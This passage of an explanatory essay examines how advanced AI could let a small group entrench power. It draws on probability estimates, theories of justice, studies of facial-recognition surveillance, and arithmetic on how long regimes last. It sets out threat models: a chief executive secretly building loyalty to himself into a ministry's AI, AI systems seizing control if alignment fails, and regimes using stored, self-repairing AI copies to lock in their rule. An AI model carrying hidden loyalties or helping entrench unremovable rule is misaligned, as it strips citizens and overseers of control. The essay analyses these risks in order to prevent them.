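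The estimate is mostly guesswork, as nonplus acknowledges. The ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a large guess into smaller ones can reveal inconsistencies, but it doesn't add evidence. The 23% figure is therefore not much better supported than 10% or 40% would be. The figures also come from one author, not a consensus of experts.

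The 25-person threshold also makes the estimate narrower than the bridging argument's first premise. A ruling committee of 30 would not count, even if nobody could ever remove it. On the same assumptions, the chance of entrenched control could therefore be higher than 23% if somewhat larger groups were included.

Readers may be tempted to quote 23% as the probability that a handful of people will control the future. It is a conditional probability, so an overall figure has to take into account how likely the conditions are. The part that comes from worlds with aligned superintelligence is:

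P(superintelligence this century) × P(alignment solved, given superintelligence) × 0.23

The table shows the result for several invented pairs of probabilities.

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, given superintelligence | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 80% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |

The total would be somewhat higher, because a small group might also take control with weaker AI. If the chance of superintelligence is 80%, for example, a 5% risk of extreme concentration in the remaining 20% of cases would add one percentage point. If superintelligence arrives and nobody solves alignment, AI systems may take control themselves, which is a different disaster. Someone pessimistic about alignment can therefore get a low number from this calculation without being optimistic about the future.

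Surveys do little to settle the inputs. 80,000 Hours cites one in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, the chance of automating all human occupations didn't reach 50% until 2116. Tasks and occupations are not quite the same, and neither question is about superintelligence, but the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording.

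The table gives probabilities of extreme power concentration, while the one-in-a-million figure in the earlier research grant example is a reduction in risk. Even the lowest probability in the table is far above that figure, but the grant's value depends on how much it would lower the risk. A foundation could accept a 9% chance of extreme power concentration and still doubt that its money would change it. Extreme power concentration is a tail risk here because its probability is so uncertain, and nothing in the estimate suggests that the probability is tiny.

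### What competition between developers can prevent

The strongest evidence against the more dramatic scenarios is that no AI company currently has a large lead. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other in capabilities. As long as this continues, customers can switch between companies, a government can ask one company to help inspect another's systems, and nobody has anything close to the 25-year lead in the growth example.

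Competition could increase. 80,000 Hours suggests that developers might come to rely less on expensive initial training and more on extra computation when a model is in use, which could help new companies catch up. Open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run, also spread access. However, running a model on a large scale still requires many chips, and Nvidia dominates the market for those.

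A lead of a few months could also become much more important than it is now. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI systems, which would then make further improvements even faster. Suppose one company has a three-month lead when its progress becomes ten times faster. By the time its nearest competitor reaches the same point, the company has made two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. If the competitor then speeds up in the same way, it may remain three months behind, but the difference in what the two companies can do will be much larger. Progress might instead soon slow down again and let the others catch up. Evidence from a period of steadier progress cannot show which will happen.

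Close competition between companies mainly reduces the risk that one of them will take over, which nonplus considers less likely than a seizure of power by a head of government. It offers much less protection against a government that can give orders to every company in its territory. It also does not keep workers and taxpayers from losing their leverage, since ten rival companies can replace them as thoroughly as one company could, and perhaps sooner.

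## Why concentrated power over AI is unjust

The second premise of the bridging argument is that entrenched control by a small group would be a grave injustice, continuous with existing injustices. Few people would dispute this if the group starved or imprisoned everyone else, but it is harder to say why its control would be unjust if it treated people well.

The disabled benefit claimant could complain that she gets less than a fair share of what her society produces, that officials can stop her payments whenever they like, or that other people have a say in how the agency treats her while she has none. John Rawls, Philip Pettit and Niko Kolodny have each worked out one of these complaints in detail. The complaints often arise together, but a government can remedy one without remedying the others.

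### Unfair shares

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, including the right to vote and stand for office. They would then allow social and economic inequalities on two conditions. Equally talented and motivated people must have the same chance of reaching desirable positions, whatever their family background. The inequalities must also benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, which Rawls called the difference principle.

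Under the difference principle, an inequality can be unjust even if everyone gains. Suppose the poorest group in a country lives on $20,000 a year before advanced AI arrives and $30,000 afterwards, while the owners of AI companies become billionaires. If different tax rules would have raised the poorest group to $40,000, the existing rules are unjust even though they left nobody worse off. But if higher taxes would have slowed growth and left that group at $25,000, the principle permits the owners' billions.

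Rawls applied his principles to the "basic structure" of society, its main institutions such as property law, taxation and schooling. A state therefore does wrong if it keeps rules that let income from AI collect in a few hands when other rules would do more for the poorest. A company that makes enormous profits under fair rules does not commit this kind of wrong, though it may well spend some of the profits lobbying against fair rules.

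In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls preferred to spread the ownership of capital widely from the start, rather than rely on taxing the gains and spending them on those with least. He worried that a small class owning most of the productive capital would come to control political life as well, however generous the welfare payments.

Employment also matters on this view, because a first job is how many people without family wealth get ahead. If AI closed entry-level jobs to young people, only the children of the rich could wait or live off investments. But falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI would be ambiguous evidence of AI's effect, because high interest rates or earlier overhiring might explain part of it. It also wouldn't show that power had become concentrated, since many competing employers can each stop hiring graduates.

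### Domination

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) starts from the Roman idea that a slave is unfree because he has a master, however much the master lets him do. It defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person is dominated in a choice if someone else has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will.

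Pettit gives the example of an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out about the government. At election time the boss lets her say what she likes, but because she depends on the boss's permission, on Pettit's view she has latitude but not liberty.

Pettit does not object to every power to interfere, since almost anyone can interfere with almost anyone else in some small way. He is concerned with the basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking, associating, moving house and making contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The protection need not be absolute, and strong social norms can sometimes provide it where the law does not.

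A state dominates its citizens if officials can silence, detain or impoverish them as they please. In the Chinese province of Henan, for example, a colour-coded health app determined whether people could travel or enter public places during the pandemic. In 2022, when depositors who had lost access to their savings planned to protest, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them at home (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). If officials could change any code at will, they also dominated the residents whose codes stayed green, because those residents could travel only as long as officials allowed it.

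States need coercive power to protect people from one another, so abolishing that power would not end domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argued that a state can use force without dominating its citizens if they share equally in controlling the state. Such control requires outside checks on officials, such as elections and courts. An official's good character is not enough, because citizens would then depend on the official staying good.

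A company can dominate its employees, as in Pettit's example, and perhaps also people who depend on its products. Suppose a hospital cannot run without one company's AI, and the company is free to end the hospital's access at any time and for any reason. Even if the company has never done so and says it never will, its power over the hospital, and through the hospital over the patients, is unchecked. A lower price would not change this, but an enforceable contract, a second supplier, or the right to keep running a copy of the system would help.

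Pettit also holds that a person can be dominated without knowing it, although the person dominating them must know he has that power. If a chief executive had built a secret loyalty to himself into a ministry's AI, the public would be under his power from the day he could use that loyalty, even if nobody else discovered it for years.

### Inferior standing

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2024) argues that fair distribution and the protection of natural rights cannot explain everything that people find wrong with hierarchy. He thinks people also have a claim against being placed below another person, and that many familiar ideas about democracy and equality depend on this claim. A person can be placed below another by having less power or authority, or by getting less regard from others without deserving less.

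Someone may have power over me, as my boss does, or may simply have more power over other people than I have. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny illustrates the second case with a society where drivers often pick up white hitchhikers and never pick up black ones. A driver who passes a black hitchhiker does not seem to interfere with his choices. But white people still have a power to get others to give them a lift that black people lack.

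Kolodny's account is especially relevant to wealthy AI developers because it compares how much influence people have. An executive who can persuade a minister to rewrite a law may have no power to interfere with a particular nurse or bus driver, but he still has far more influence than they do over the rules they all live under. On Kolodny's account, that difference is enough to give the bus driver a complaint unless something tempers it, whereas Pettit's account requires that someone be able to interfere with her.

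In a state, the wrong is that some people rule while others lack an equal opportunity to influence the rulers' decisions. Officials may hold more power than ordinary citizens, but Kolodny thinks they act democratically only if they try to carry out the will of the people, as formed by a process that gives everyone an equal opportunity for influence. In a company, the complaint is against the people who run or own it, because he thinks only natural persons can be anyone's superiors. The remedy is either to give everyone equal influence over the decisions or to change the institutions so that nobody has more power than anyone else, so paying every citizen a dividend would not remedy the wrong.

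### A ruler who makes everyone rich

The generous ruler has made everyone rich and harms nobody, but nobody can remove him. His case is a good test of the three accounts because it lacks most of the usual reasons for complaint.

The distributive complaint is the weakest one here. A ruler satisfies the difference principle if the poorest people under his rule have more than they would have under any other arrangement. Making everyone rich isn't enough, since the poorest might have been richer still, and his subjects cannot make him find out whether that is so. But his power doesn't rule out a fair distribution of income, and he could open every job except his own to fair competition.

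Rawls would still reject this ruler. He gave the basic liberties priority over income, so no amount of money would make up for losing the vote. The test shows only that a complaint about shares of income and opportunity is not an objection to the ruler's power itself.

Pettit would say that all of the ruler's subjects are dominated. In an interview with Persuasion, he describes a Roman slave whose master is kind and so gullible that the slave can do almost anything he likes. The slave is still unfree, because he has a master. The ruler's subjects live better than the slave, but they too can act as they wish only while the ruler lets them.

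The ruler's subjects are also inferior to him in Kolodny's sense, even though they are equal to one another, because he makes all the public decisions and they make none.

The two accounts may disagree about a ruler who retires and lets an elected parliament govern, but keeps AI systems that would obey him. Pettit reads Kolodny as holding that subordination has to register with the people involved, so that a powerful person can undo it by refusing to use or endorse his power. On that reading, a retired ruler who sincerely disowned his power, and to whom nobody deferred, would no longer subordinate the voters, though he would still dominate them. The accounts may also disagree about Hadshar's scenario, in which oligarchs secretly shape what contented voters believe. Pettit counts deception as interference, so the voters are clearly dominated, but on his reading of Kolodny it is less clear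 that they are subordinate if they never notice. Kolodny might reply that the gap in power is enough for subordination, since his description of greater comparative power refers only to that gap.

If domination is wrong in itself, one person ruling the whole world would be about as serious an injustice as possible without cruelty. Someone might doubt this because employees are subject to their bosses' power every day, and few people compare that with slavery. But an employee can usually look for another job, her boss controls only part of her life, and a citizen of a bad country can sometimes leave it. A world ruler would have power over every basic liberty, his subjects would have nowhere to go, and their children would be born into the same position.

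People who care about power only because of what the powerful do with it will probably not be persuaded. They can still object that the ruler may change his mind or be succeeded by someone worse, but then they are objecting to a risk. Whether a rich but unfree future would also be a catastrophe is a separate question.

Kolodny's and Pettit's accounts also fit less well a future in which no human being controls an automated economy. Nobody would stand above anybody else in Kolodny's sense, and it is hard to say who would be dominating whom. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends a broader view based on the work of Dorothea Gädeke, who holds that social norms and practices can dominate people even where no particular person does. Kolodny replies that talk of domination is strained unless one can identify a person, group or thing that dominates. If he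 is right, rule by a small group is unjust in a way that a drift into powerlessness is not, even if people lose as much influence in both.

### Surveillance and protest

The best evidence that AI already strengthens unchecked power comes from facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. They identified 28,023 of these as contracts between public security agencies, such as police departments, and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

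They first found that when unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, the local security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that the agencies were buying in response to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases work. Agencies that expect trouble buy more, so places with a lot of facial recognition might also have a lot of protests even if the technology suppresses them. Unrest often breaks out in several Chinese cities at once, and local weather such as rain and thunder affects whether it spreads to a particular place. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to predict unrest, then checked whether less of it occurred where security agencies had already bought more AI.

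When the stock of facial-recognition AI was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller, so weather that would otherwise have produced four extra incidents produced roughly three. Where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign that some local governments are more modern or better run.

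AI could also entrench a regime by replacing people who might refuse orders. An early, partial version of this has appeared in police departments that bought AI, which hired fewer officers a year later and assigned a larger share of new recruits to desk jobs. Repression also helped pay for technology that other governments could buy. Within two years of a first contract issued after unrest, the companies supplying the AI had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers, and had become about three times as likely to start exporting.

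Although the weather is close to random, cities choose when to buy facial recognition, and a city that buys it after a protest may also recruit informers or put pressure on local organizers. Beraja and colleagues tested some of these other explanations, including past unrest and police hiring, and found that they did not account for the result. The main estimate is also imprecise, and in two of its four versions it passes only a lenient test of statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues explicitly do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. The study supports the more modest claim that AI helps a government that already dominates its citizens keep them from protesting.

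*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer conference paper, reaches a similar conclusion with different data. It uses 8.2 million street-view images to locate surveillance cameras in China and compares them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone did not reliably reduce a city's total. They discouraged protests within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched places, and some protests may have moved slightly further away. The paper suggests that facial recognition matters more because it lets the authorities identify organizers and stop them before a crowd forms. However, the city-level result is an association, so other differences between cities could explain some of it.

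Surveillance can silence people without anyone arresting them. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* describes a survey experiment that David Karpa ran with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Respondents who read a short reminder that the government can access their online activity were 3.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose "prefer not to answer" on sensitive political questions, but no more likely to do so on a harmless question about working hours. Almost all of the effect came from people who followed foreign media, among whom it was 6.1 points. Promising respondents that encryption would keep their answers confidential did not make them more willing to answer.

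The reminder did not mention AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much AI adds. But it comes close to measuring the fear that Pettit describes, because these people kept quiet after a reminder of what the government could do, though nobody had interfered with them. An economist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) makes a related point, that autocracies may come to look less violent because they can deter unrest before it starts. A government with few political prisoners may therefore dominate its people more than one with many.

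Anastasopoulos and Lian think people overestimate what this technology can do, above all when governments use it to predict who will become a threat. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real opponents of the regime. It will find nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can't investigate them all, and those they do investigate may turn against the government. In Iran, cameras that identified women without headscarves did not stop the women's defiance or prevent the huge protests of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the regime survived through extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people.

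This is a good reason to doubt that AI surveillance can currently keep a regime in power without armed men, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the surveillance is unjust. It has exposed the 10,000 innocent people to the police for nothing, and officials can use it against anyone they choose even if it is inaccurate.

Governments outside China and Iran also use AI for surveillance. A March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* reports that the study found little independent evidence that surveillance cameras reduce crime, and clearer evidence that they appear along protest routes and around opposition activity.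 These locations suggest that the governments want to monitor protesters and opponents, but don't show that the cameras are effective. In the United States, tools that would help immigration authorities choose whom to deport have drawn scrutiny, according to *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026).

### Autocracy and market shares

Global measures of democracy have worsened sharply, but they provide little evidence about AI. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Autocracies now outnumber democracies 92 to 87, and only 7% of people live in liberal democracies, where elections are free and courts and legislatures effectively limit the government. According to Our World in Data, 2.2 billion people had democratic rights in 2025, down from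 3.9 billion in 2016. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that drop, so the total depends heavily on how experts classify India.

Media censorship was the most common tactic in the 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic, and Nord and colleagues found it in 32 of them. Governments have censored newspapers for centuries without AI. AI may make censorship easier, but a count of autocracies cannot separate its effect from those of polarization, economic discontent or ambitious presidents. Whatever the cause, the figures show that most people already live under rulers they cannot vote out, which supports the word "continuous" in the second premise.

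Control over the inputs to AI is also concentrated. Nvidia has a large share of the market for AI chips, and Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. They also report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. AI has made all these positions far more valuable, but TSMC already led in advanced chipmaking, and the three cloud companies already dominated their market, before the current boom.

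To show that a supplier dominates its customers, one has to show what they would lose if it turned against them, and whether a court or a competitor would protect them. A large market share does not show this. Amazon does not dominate a customer who can move to Google in a week. Even a small company can dominate a town if it is the only employer.

Political spending is more direct evidence of unequal influence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia spent a combined $11 million on lobbying in the United States in 2025, more than ten times what they spent in 2023. Large technology companies are now the second-biggest industry lobby in Washington, after the drug industry. Lobbying doesn't always succeed, and companies often lobby against one another. But few citizens could pay for even one meeting's worth of lobbying, and Kolodny would object to that inequality whether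 or not the companies get what they want.

The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that as hospitals, banks and public agencies adopt AI, the companies that control the underlying models begin to set rules that public institutions used to set. His argument is about where things are heading, and he does not measure how far the process has gone. If he is right, a competition authority could miss the main injustice entirely, because prices might fall throughout.

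### Power gained by fair exchange

Robert Nozick would deny that any of these companies has wronged anyone merely by becoming powerful. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquire without wronging others and to whatever others freely give them. In his best-known example, a million people each choose to pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick argues that if the distribution was just before they paid, it is still just afterward.

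An AI company could describe itself in the same way. Hundreds of millions of people chose to use its product, and investors chose to fund it. A government that took the proceeds would be punishing the company for offering something people wanted. Workers could not complain that its product had replaced them either, since Nozick did not think people are entitled to protection from competition.

Nozick limited what people may own. He argued that nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, because this leaves others worse off than if he had never taken it. A medical researcher who invents a drug may set his own terms, since others can still get the ingredients and are no worse off than before the drug existed. A company that builds a better model resembles the researcher, but one that buys up nearly all the electricity or advanced chips its rivals need looks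 more like the owner of the waterhole. Nozick also held that past theft calls for compensation. If AI companies took the data for their models without any right to it, as the Distributed AI Research Institute alleges, some of their wealth is unjustly held by Nozick's own standard.

Even if every transaction was fair, this defence does not justify power over people who never agreed to it. Someone who pays for a chatbot has not agreed to let its makers decide her country's foreign policy. Nozick was willing to let a person sell himself into slavery, so he might have accepted even that agreement from someone who really made it. But no number of sales to other people can give the company a right to rule over her neighbour, who never bought anything from it, or over children who are not yet born, because they have agreed to nothing.

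Nozick's argument therefore works best against the distributive complaint. It may justify a very large fortune, but not uncheckable power over people's basic liberties. It also doesn't apply to a president who stages a coup, and nonplus attributes more than half the risk of extreme concentration to routes that involve a head of government.

### AI for people who had no power

The last objection is that AI may equalize power more than it concentrates it. Rich people have always been able to pay for lawyers, doctors, tutors and accountants. A cheap AI system can give some of that help to people who could never afford it. The claimant the agency refused could use one to find the relevant rule, write an appeal and track the deadlines. If thousands of claimants did this, the agency might have to become more careful. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect people under surveillance to benefit too, as they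 learn how it works and get better digital tools of their own.

These gains are real, and critics of AI companies sometimes overlook them. They matter most on the distributive account, because the people who had least may gain the most. They can also reduce domination, since an employee who can use AI to start her own business has less to fear from her boss.

A few people can control an AI that many people use. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI available to almost everyone and still captures nearly all of the economic benefit. People may also grow more dependent on AI as they benefit more from it. If someone comes to rely on her AI for medical advice, legal help and most of what she knows about politics, whoever controls it gains a power over her that no lawyer ever had. How serious this is depends on whether she could switch to another system or run one herself.

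AI helps her write a better appeal, but it also helps the agency reject appeals faster and with more convincing reasons. Whether she ends up with more power depends on whether an independent tribunal has to hear her case and can order the agency to pay. Without such a tribunal, the agency can ignore her appeal, however well her AI writes it.

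## Why entrenched rule would be a catastrophe

The bridging argument's third premise is that, by the standards people already apply to tail risks, entrenched control by a small group would be a catastrophe even if the seizure of power killed no one. Most of those standards come from work on human extinction, so they may not fit a world in which everyone survives.

### Catastrophes that humanity survives

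The most widely used definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second half covers disasters that leave people alive. His earlier paper *Existential risks* illustrates the idea with individual cases, and groups a life sentence in prison with death and severe brain injury because it radically reduces a person's ability to live the life she hopes for. Humanity under a tyrant whom nobody could ever remove would be in much the same position as the prisoner.

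Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, and entrenched rule could fall into either of two. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature it could feasibly attain. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. In "flawed realization", humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can feasibly correct this. An example would be a world ruler who used advanced technology mainly to glorify himself.

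In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the passage in which he applies this to a totalitarian state that controls the whole world, which he calls an "enforced" dystopia. For Ord, such a state is an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, so that humanity is far more likely to collapse or die out when it ends than to flourish. It need not last for millions of years or be impossible to escape. If it leaves those chances open, he calls it a dark age. A regime that ruled for a thousand years and then gave way to a healthy, educated population would be a dark age, while one that ruled for 300 years, until an asteroid it had failed to deflect killed everyone, would be an existential catastrophe.

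These definitions give great weight to the future, and Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on the reason. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is larger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because killing everyone also prevents all later generations from existing, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Similarly, a world dictatorship that fell after fifty years would be terrible, but one that lasted as long as humanity would also harm everyone born later.

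Philosophers disagree about when a catastrophe of this kind has happened. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether to judge it ex ante, by what one could expect at the time, or ex post, by how history turned out. Suppose a clique takes over the world with a 90% chance of never losing control, but a lucky mutiny removes it fifteen years later. Judged ex ante, the takeover destroyed most of the expected value of the future, even though ex post it caused only fifteen bad years. Anyone deciding what to prevent has to judge ex ante, because nobody can know about the mutiny in advance. Greaves also asks whether an ex ante definition should refer to lost expected value or lost potential. The clique's takeover is a clearer case of lost expected value, since a mutiny was possible all along.

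Bostrom accepts that calling a future "flawed" requires a value judgement, and critics ask whose judgement it should be. *Democratising Risk* calls on researchers in the field to state their moral assumptions openly and make the field's judgements more democratic. That criticism is especially relevant to power concentration, since it would be strange to object to a few people deciding humanity's future while letting a few researchers decide which futures are acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom overlooks genocide, whose perpetrators try to permanently eliminate some ways of being human. He would probably reply that a genocide has the severity of an existential catastrophe but usually not the scope. Even so, genocide shows that injustice has already caused irreversible losses.

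### What has ended past regimes

Whether entrenched rule meets these definitions depends largely on how long it could last. The economist Bryan Caplan addresses this question in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a book chapter about governments that killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's regime fell in war after less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death. Caplan reasons that if such regimes are inherently short-lived, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk at all. But if they ended early by luck, later rulers could learn from them, and the risk would be among the most important.

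Caplan thinks that whether a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession. The next generation of leaders sees that freer countries are richer, loses faith in the system and loosens it. A regime can prevent this by isolating its future leaders, but then it falls dangerously behind its rivals. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem. The great political danger, in his view, is movement towards world government, because it would leave no freer country for future leaders to compare with their own.

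The record supports part of this. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. A ruler's death may still change how the regime behaves, which is what Caplan claims. North Korea fits his theory badly. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, a rich democracy, but he did not noticeably relax the system he inherited in 2011.

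AI might remove the need for a successor. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) suggests that a regime could encode its ideology and objectives in an AI system that persists after its founders die. The extreme case of entrenchment is lock-in, in which a set of values or a holder of power becomes practically impossible to displace. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, which could do any mental work a person can, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values and have institutions pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

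Digital information can be copied exactly, whereas each human generation has to teach the next and never does so perfectly. A regime could keep copies of its instructions in different places, compare them regularly and repair any that differed. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and every year repairs any copy that differs from the other two. The system fails only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%. With five copies, at least three would have to be corrupted in the same year, and the chance drops to about 10 × 0.01³, or 0.001%.

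Situations would still arise that the instructions did not cover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the institution could consult stored AI systems that reason as its founders wanted, and restart them from the original copy whenever they began to drift. They assume that the AI reliably pursues the values its makers choose and that no rival can challenge the institution. They claim that lock-in would be feasible, not that anyone is likely to attempt it or succeed.

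Other members of the elite are a more common threat to a ruler than old age or the public. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed about two thirds of them, while popular uprisings removed about one in nine. A ruler with loyal machines would need fewer insiders and could screen the ones he kept. 80,000 Hours worries that better lie detection, based on machine learning or brain imaging, would let a regime refuse or remove anyone who was not a true believer. Caplan, in a passage he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, imagines a regime using genetic tests for the same purpose, because political orientation is partly heritable. Genetic tests seem less promising for a dictator, since genes can predict one person's loyalty poorly even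 when a trait is partly heritable in a population.

Popular revolt would become harder if AI could watch everyone. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that an autocracy with very powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and suppress dissent before it had fully formed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'* reports that he also argued that democracies could misuse the same tools, and points out that his company sells AI to governments. Ord thinks technology could favour either side, because the internet and encrypted messages also help people organize. But he sees a credible chance that the balance will shift towards control.

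Foreign rivals defeated Hitler, and comparison with them helped to discredit Soviet rule. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no rivals, so it could also survive much worse mistakes with no one to exploit them. The last of the usual causes of a regime's fall is a gradual change in what people and their leaders believe. *Stable totalitarianism* calls this "value drift" and lists it with external forces and internal resistance among the things that every past totalitarian regime has eventually succumbed to. Stored instructions that do not drift would mainly protect against this cause, but only if the machines enforcing them could also deal with everyone who had changed their mind.

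### The arithmetic of persistence

The earlier example of regimes with a constant yearly chance of collapse can be extended to much longer periods. If that chance is *h*, a regime's chance of lasting *t* years is:

P(lasts *t* years) = (1 − *h*)^*t*

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Average lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | practically zero | 20 years |
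| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 10,000 years |

Most modern autocracies are near the top of the table. Barbara Geddes, in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), found that after the Second World War military regimes lasted about nine years on average, dictatorships built around one person about fifteen, and single-party regimes about twenty-three. Those averages correspond to yearly chances of collapse of roughly 11%, 7% and 4%.

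The long survival of a few tyrannies is weak evidence that anyone has found a way to make tyranny stable. Communist rule in the Soviet Union lasted 74 years, and the Kim family's rule in North Korea has lasted longer. But if a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, it has about a 2% chance of reaching 75 years, so we would expect about six of 280 autocracies to last that long by luck. Some older dynasties lasted much longer. The Ottomans ruled for about six centuries, but they controlled daily life far less closely than a totalitarian state does, and palace factions deposed many of the sultans.

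To cut a regime's risk of collapse from 5% a year to 0.1%, AI would have to remove 98% of that risk. Removing one cause is not nearly enough. If coups account for two thirds of the 5% and loyal machines make them impossible, the remaining risk is about 1.7% a year. The regime would then have a 19% chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting a millennium.

However, nobody knows what the yearly chance would be for a regime with advanced AI, and that uncertainty makes long survival more likely than the average suggests. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI makes no difference and the regime faces a 5% risk of collapse each year, and a 10% chance that AI lowers this to 0.1%. The average yearly risk is then about 4.5%, and a regime that faced exactly that risk would have a 1% chance of lasting a century. But the true chance is:

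0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.905 ≈ 0.096

That is almost ten times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which AI works as the ruler hopes. So evidence that most dictatorships are fragile does little to rule out a long-lived one, unless it also shows that AI could not make a regime much more stable than any before it.

The same arithmetic helps judge published estimates. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. Even if such a government faced only a 0.1% risk of collapse each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting that long, so the probability of its arising would have to be about 14%. At a 1% yearly risk, the 5% estimate would be impossible. The estimate therefore assumes a regime far more stable than any modern one. Caplan called his figure guesswork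 and said that readers who came away from the chapter afraid for their own future were taking him too seriously.

80,000 Hours thought the risk was much lower than 5%, because most long-lasting totalitarianism would not last forever. But Caplan had estimated the chance of it lasting a thousand years, so the two disagree less than they seem to. A later edition of the 80,000 Hours article puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on a calculation it describes as highly simplified. These figures cover only totalitarian rule, so they leave out the generous ruler and Hadshar's comfortable oligarchy, which could be just as hard to remove.

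### Why the rule might not last

Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* he names it as one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could determine the very long-run future. He describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's later report fills in much of the technical argument, but lock-in also requires a regime to survive its internal politics.

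The first difficulty is drift. A system must keep learning to handle new problems well, but learning may change it in ways its founders did not intend. Restarting stored advisers from the original copy keeps them loyal, but advisers with no memory of the last two centuries may be bad at governing. The rulers may also change the instructions on purpose. Rulers who live for a very long time may grow bored or come to regret what they did, and any heirs may want something else.

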